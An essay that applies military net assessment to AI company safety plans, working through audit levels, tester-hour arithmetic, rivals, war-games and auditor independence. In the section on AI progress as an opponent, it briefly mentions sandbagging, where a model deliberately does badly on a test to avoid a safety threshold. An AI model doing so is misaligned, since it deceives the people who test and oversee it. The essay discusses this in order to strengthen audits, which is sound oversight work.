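| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Mostly what the company says, plus interviews with key staff |
| AAL-2 | Several months | $1 million or more | How the company allocates computing power, how it made decisions, what went wrong before |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Full computing accounts, and access to any employee or decision |
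| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | The same, with surprise inspections and hardware checks to catch deception |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at the time and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle for a company as large as Anthropic.

They also warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusion is true of one part of a company but not of the whole. An auditor might examine a well-controlled public product and miss a riskier model that only employees use. The same error can occur when assessing means, if the company has plenty of people testing its flagship model and nobody testing the internal one.

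An auditor who followed this proposal could confirm that a company had six testers and that they had followed its written procedures. The proposal is less useful for judging whether six would be enough next year. Brundage and colleagues do want such forecasts for the auditors themselves, with regular public reports on how much auditing capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They also point out that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so a company could pass an audit against its own undemanding policy.

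AI companies have begun to accept outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would make outside reviews compulsory. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. These promises are easier to check than most because they have deadlines. But a company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, so an assessor would also want to know how many hours of work the contract buys.

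### Listing the promises

An assessor could go further, as in this hypothetical example. A company's safety plan contains four promises. For each one, the assessor writes down what triggers it, what it requires and what the company has available to meet it.

| Promise | Falls due | Requires | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every new model before release | 8 times a year | 600 hours each, 4,800 in all | 6,000 hours from six testers |
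| Investigate serious incidents at once | Whenever one happens | Three testers for two months | The same six testers |
| Help outside auditors check the tests | Every January | 300 hours from the people who ran them | The same six testers |
| Stop a dangerous training run within an hour | At any time of day or night | Someone on duty with permission to stop it | One manager, in office hours |

Real safety plans seldom give figures like those in the third column. If a plan promises only "thorough" testing, the assessor has to ask the testers how long the last few models took to test, and record the 600 hours as an estimate.

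The fourth column needs just as much care. Six full-time testers might each work 1,800 hours a year, or 10,800 in all. But meetings, training and repairs to the test software take up much of that time, leaving each tester about 1,000 hours for tests. If the tests require 4,800 hours, a company that counted all working hours would think it had 6,000 to spare, when it has about 1,200.

The promise to stop a training run depends on having someone on duty who is authorized to stop it. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five such people working 40 hours each, and the company has one. Hiring more testers would not close this gap unless the company gave some of them permission to stop a run.

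### The same six people

The company can keep each of the other three promises if nothing else happens. But like the interceptors that the United States has promised to several allies, the testers can be in only one place at a time. An incident that occupies half of them for two months costs:

3 testers × 1,000 hours a year × 2/12 = 500 hours

That cuts the year's margin from 1,200 hours to 700. Helping the auditors cuts it to 400, and a second incident would leave the company 100 hours short.

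Annual totals also hide temporary shortages. If the company spreads its releases evenly, it needs 800 hours of testing in any two months and normally has 1,000. During the incident it has only 500, so it is 300 hours short for those two months, even though it has 700 to spare over the year. The testers can catch up afterwards, but only if the company delays a release.

An assessor who looked at each team's plan separately would probably miss this. The teams behind the incident plan and the testing plan both assumed that testers would be available. Bracken found the same problem in large bureaucracies, where everyone assumes that somebody else is putting the pieces together.

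### How long the margin lasts

So far nothing has grown. Suppose that the company's need for testing doubles every year, because it builds more models and each takes longer to test, while hiring increases its testers' hours by 25 per cent a year. After *t* years it needs 4,800 × 2^*t* hours a year and has 6,000 × 1.25^*t*. The two are equal when:

*t* = ln(6,000 ÷ 4,800) ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.25) = ln 1.25 ÷ (ln 2 − ln 1.25) ≈ 0.47 years

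The number 1.25 appears twice by coincidence. In the numerator, it is the company's capacity divided by the present need, and in the denominator, it is the yearly growth in staff hours.

| | Needed (hours a year) | Available (hours a year) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4,800 | 6,000 | 1,200 to spare |
| After 6 months | 6,790 | 6,710 | 80 short |
| After 1 year | 9,600 | 7,500 | 2,100 short |
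| After 2 years | 19,200 | 9,375 | 9,825 short |

In this example, the 25 per cent margin is gone in less than six months. Over the first year, the company would need about 6,900 hours and have about 6,700, even without an incident. Adding six testers at the start, which would double the team to twelve, would make the margin last just under two years, about eighteen months longer.

The assessor won't know the growth rates exactly, so they should try others. If the need grew by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling, the margin would last about fifteen months. The company would still run short within two years, which is probably all its directors need to know. Bracken advises net assessors to "model simple and think complex", so this calculation doesn't need more detail. It is harder to find out why the need is growing and whether the company could slow it.

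### Who is the opponent?

In a military assessment, Red is usually obvious. A safety plan could have several opponents, and the company's position changes with each.

| Opponent | What it makes the company do | Needed | Available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | Release 12 models a year to keep up | 7,200 hours | 6,000 hours | 1,200 hours short |
| A rival state trying to steal its models | Guard them with ten security specialists | 10 specialists | 4 specialists | 6 specialists short |
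| Criminals who look for ways round its safeguards | Recheck 8 released models every three months, for 100 hours each | 8,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 2,000 hours short |
| AI progress | Do twice as much testing in a year's time | 9,600 hours | 7,500 hours | 2,100 hours short |

A comparison with rival developers can be falsely reassuring. If rivals test each model for 400 hours, the company is ahead with 600, but that may still be too few to find a dangerous capability. Competition can also lower the company's testing standard. The company could test twelve models with its present staff by cutting each test to 500 hours, and its accounts would then show no shortfall. An assessor should therefore record every change in test length and the reason for it.

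A company that falls behind because it waits for its testers may lose less than its executives fear. RAND argues that firms or nations that lose the initial race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they manage its risks better.

A rival state calls for different measures, since more testing does not prevent theft. Comparing states is also difficult. Futurism quotes a Stanford report that put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor in March 2026. In 2025, private investment in AI was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 21 to 1. Either Chinese developers get far more from each dollar or the totals leave out much of what they use. Brookings (2026) suggests the second explanation is at least partly right, because private investment drives AI development in the United States while state planning drives it in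 China. Analysts who counted only private money would be mirror-imaging, or measuring China by an American standard.

Criminals have a different advantage, which is that they need to succeed only once. If a safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one in a thousand gets through is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

A company can truthfully report the 99.9 per cent figure, but a customer who wants to know the chance that anyone will get through needs the 63 per cent figure.

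AI progress is the oddest opponent because it has no government, doctrine or plans. It mostly doesn't react to what the company does, except that a model may deliberately do badly on a test to avoid triggering a safety threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for this, which is called sandbagging, from AAL-2 upwards. Unlike a country facing an enemy, the company also controls part of its opponent, because it decides how many models to build. If the growth in testing came entirely from longer tests, a year from now each model would take 1,200 hours to test, and the company could fully test six models instead of eight.

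For most safety plans, AI progress is the best opponent to assess first. It affects every developer, and a company can measure the growth of its own workload without intelligence about a foreign state. The assessor should then repeat the assessment for the other opponents, since a company that keeps up with testing may still be vulnerable to theft.

### Rehearsing a bad month

Skypek's four pillars of a net assessment are trends, asymmetries, scenarios and doctrine, meaning how a force intends to fight. For an AI company, the equivalent of doctrine is what its people do when a safety test is running late. They may not know what they would do until they have to choose, so a game is a good way to find out.

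RAND has run games for government about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice on how Washington should respond to AGI depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An exercise for a safety plan could be much smaller and use the people who would have to carry out the plan.

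Control, the referee, tells the fictional company's executives that three of their six testers are busy with an incident, a new model is ready for testing, and a rival will release a similar one in four weeks. Testing the model would take all six testers just over five weeks, or the three who are free more than ten. The executives can wait, shorten the test or take people off the incident. While they argue, Control announces that a training run is behaving strangely and that the manager who can stop it is on a plane.

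Control should then run the game again with the rival's release three months away. If the executives wait for the full test this time, the assessor has learned that the testing promise depends on what competitors do, a condition the plan doesn't mention.

Players with nothing at stake may be braver than they would be in real life, so the assessor should compare their choices with what the company did the last time a test ran late.

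### Writing the diagnosis

The assessor can now answer the four questions that Marshall set in 1973:

- **Is there a problem?** Yes, although the company has 1,200 more testing hours this year than its current workload requires.
- **How big is it?** One incident would leave the company 300 hours short while it lasted, and nobody can stop a training run at night.
- **Is it getting better or worse?** Worse. The margin will probably disappear in six to fifteen months.
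- **What is causing it?** Testing is growing faster than hiring, three promises rely on the same six people, and one manager holds all the authority to stop a run.

The assessor should note how sure they are of each answer. The number of testers is a fact, the 600 hours is an average across recent models, and the growth rates are guesses with a range. The assessor should also state when the report expires. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions their findings depend on, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. Here, the findings might lapse if a tester left, if the company scheduled a ninth model or if testing a model took more than 700 hours.

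The assessor leaves the choice between hiring, releasing fewer models and promising less to the executives. Otherwise they could dismiss the findings as a bid for a bigger safety budget, especially if the assessor works for the safety team.

### Promises about unsolved problems

Testing eight models is a well-defined job, but nobody has solved the problem of making an AI system reliably safe when it is far more capable than people, and nobody knows how many researchers or chips that would take. Critics can fairly object that, without knowing what is required, the assessor can't calculate how far the available resources fall short.

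The assessor can separate promises to do work from promises to achieve a result. A company that promises 10,000 hours of research can show that it did them. If it promises a solution, the assessor can ask several experts for the minimum number of hours they think it would take. Suppose they say 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000. A company with 3,000 hours falls short of every estimate, so their disagreement doesn't affect the conclusion. If it has 30,000, nobody knows whether that is enough, and the assessor should say so if the company's plan implies otherwise.

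Bracken makes the related point that nobody may have made an estimate for a neglected problem, even a wrong one. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to such a problem without explaining why a fifth was the right amount. Even a poor estimate of how much was needed would have let outsiders challenge the reasoning.

A company could exceed the highest estimate of the hours needed and still fail, because more hours may not solve the problem at all. So the assessor can show that a plan has too few hours, but can never certify that it has enough.

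### Twenty years or six months

The Office of Net Assessment looked decades ahead and sometimes spent six to eight years on a single assessment. At that pace, the invented company's margin would have disappeared before the office had chosen its measures. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues think some findings could become misleading within days or weeks.

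How far ahead an assessment should look depends on how long it takes to get more of whatever is scarce. If the company needs nine months to recruit and train a tester, and its margin will run out in less than six, hiring can no longer prevent a shortfall. The company could still delay a release, because that decision takes only a day. An assessor looking only three months ahead would miss the shortfall, though looking twenty years ahead would mean guessing.

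Different parts of the assessment also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year, its training runs and releases as they happen, and its system settings continuously. An assessor could review means in the same way, by checking each year who has authority, recounting hours before each release and recording computing power automatically.

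Twenty-year trends are still useful for some questions about AI, such as how legislatures and courts will adapt to it, because those institutions change slowly even if AI models do not. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) describes a 2016 study in which the Office of Net Assessment identified a "Cambrian explosion" in robotics and AI that would make warfare cheaper and expensive weapons less of an advantage. James Baker, who led the office at the time, now describes adapting institutions to AI as a multi-decade problem.

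### Who holds the records

The company controls almost everything the assessor needs. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users get at the end of 2025. Even an audit at AAL-2 would not reliably detect a hidden training run or a long-running effort to conceal one.

Outsiders can still learn something from public information. Bracken compares net assessment to Wall Street, where everyone has roughly the same data about companies but some investors use it much better than others. Anyone can count the models a company releases in a year and measure the time between each model's announcement and its release. If releases double and the company mentions no new testers, an outsider has good reason to ask whether testing has kept up, but can't tell from this alone.

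Staff hours are also less sensitive than model weights or training methods, so a company could show an auditor its testers' timesheets without helping a competitor much. If the company refused without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. This seems fair for timesheets, but a company may have a good reason to withhold detailed security records.

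Governments could require such records. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements its frontier AI law will affect AI governance elsewhere. If the state asked developers in confidence how many hours of testing they needed and how many they had, developers could answer without publicly committing to a staffing level.

### Feeding the race

Net assessment was designed for the Cold War, so using it may encourage people to see AI as another cold war. Companies have already encouraged this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* in which Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War." If a net assessment showed that China was close behind, people could use it to argue for less testing.

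*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to reject the arms race comparison for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. Brookings says that the idea of a race obscures the differences between the two countries' goals. This criticism is fair when the comparison is made carelessly, but net assessors are supposed to look for such differences, and a good assessment might conclude that the two countries are not competing for the same thing.

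A net assessment could also identify chances to cooperate. If two rivals each find that they cannot test their models properly at the present pace, both have a reason to slow down together. But it is awkward to plan for rivalry and cooperation at once. CNAS recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and also preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and Chinese officials are likely to give more weight to the second recommendation.

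An assessor can reduce the danger by reporting the company's own shortfall first and comparisons with rivals separately. Whether six testers can do the work does not depend on what is happening in Beijing. A determined executive could still quote only the comparison, which is a reason to publish both parts together.

### Assessors who need their clients

Baker joined Anthropic in May 2026 as a "strategist-in-residence", to study how AI is affecting American institutions and competition with China. Two months earlier, he had co-authored RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker et al., 2026). There is no sign that the prospect of a job influenced his work. But few people have the right expertise and AI companies pay well, so many assessors will one day want to work for a company they have assessed.

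Paying assessors creates a similar problem. A commercial auditor depends on clients who can hire someone else next year, much as the Office of Net Assessment depended on the goodwill of one defense secretary. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from a company, and avoid relying heavily on one client. In other fields, the limit is usually 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees from any one client. A firm that audited only the six companies that set dates in January, and charged them equally, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits.

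Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but it is the right question. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that inspects the auditors of American listed companies, with the power to take away an auditor's accreditation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could cite a narrow audit in its defence after an accident that the auditor was never asked to consider.

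Government assessors would not need to please a client, but they may lack the means to do the job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the US government. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls the centre's funding precarious and says it lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. A company's assessor should therefore report to the board or a regulator, and a second assessor with a different source of income should sometimes repeat the work.

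### When AI does the testing

These calculations assume that a tester's hour produces a fixed amount of testing. AI tools may soon make that assumption useless, judging by Anthropic's automated safety researchers. A company with six testers and good tools might do more testing than one with sixty testers.

Better tools delay the shortfall but do not necessarily prevent it. If they cut the time for each model from 600 hours to 300, the invented company's margin lasts just under two years, the same as if it had doubled its staff. To keep up indefinitely, the company would need each tester's output to grow by 60 per cent every year, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. The same tools help the company's developers build models faster, which adds to the testers' work.

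People may still have to do some of the work. Suppose a person has to spend 200 of the 600 hours reading results and deciding what they mean. Even if the tools did everything else instantly, the company would need 1,600 human hours a year. If that need doubled annually, the margin would last less than three years.

The assessor should therefore measure how much testing gets done and how good it is, instead of counting testers. One way is to plant known faults in a model. If people working alone find 18 out of 20 and the tools find 12 in half the time, testing with the tools is twice as fast but misses four times as many faults.
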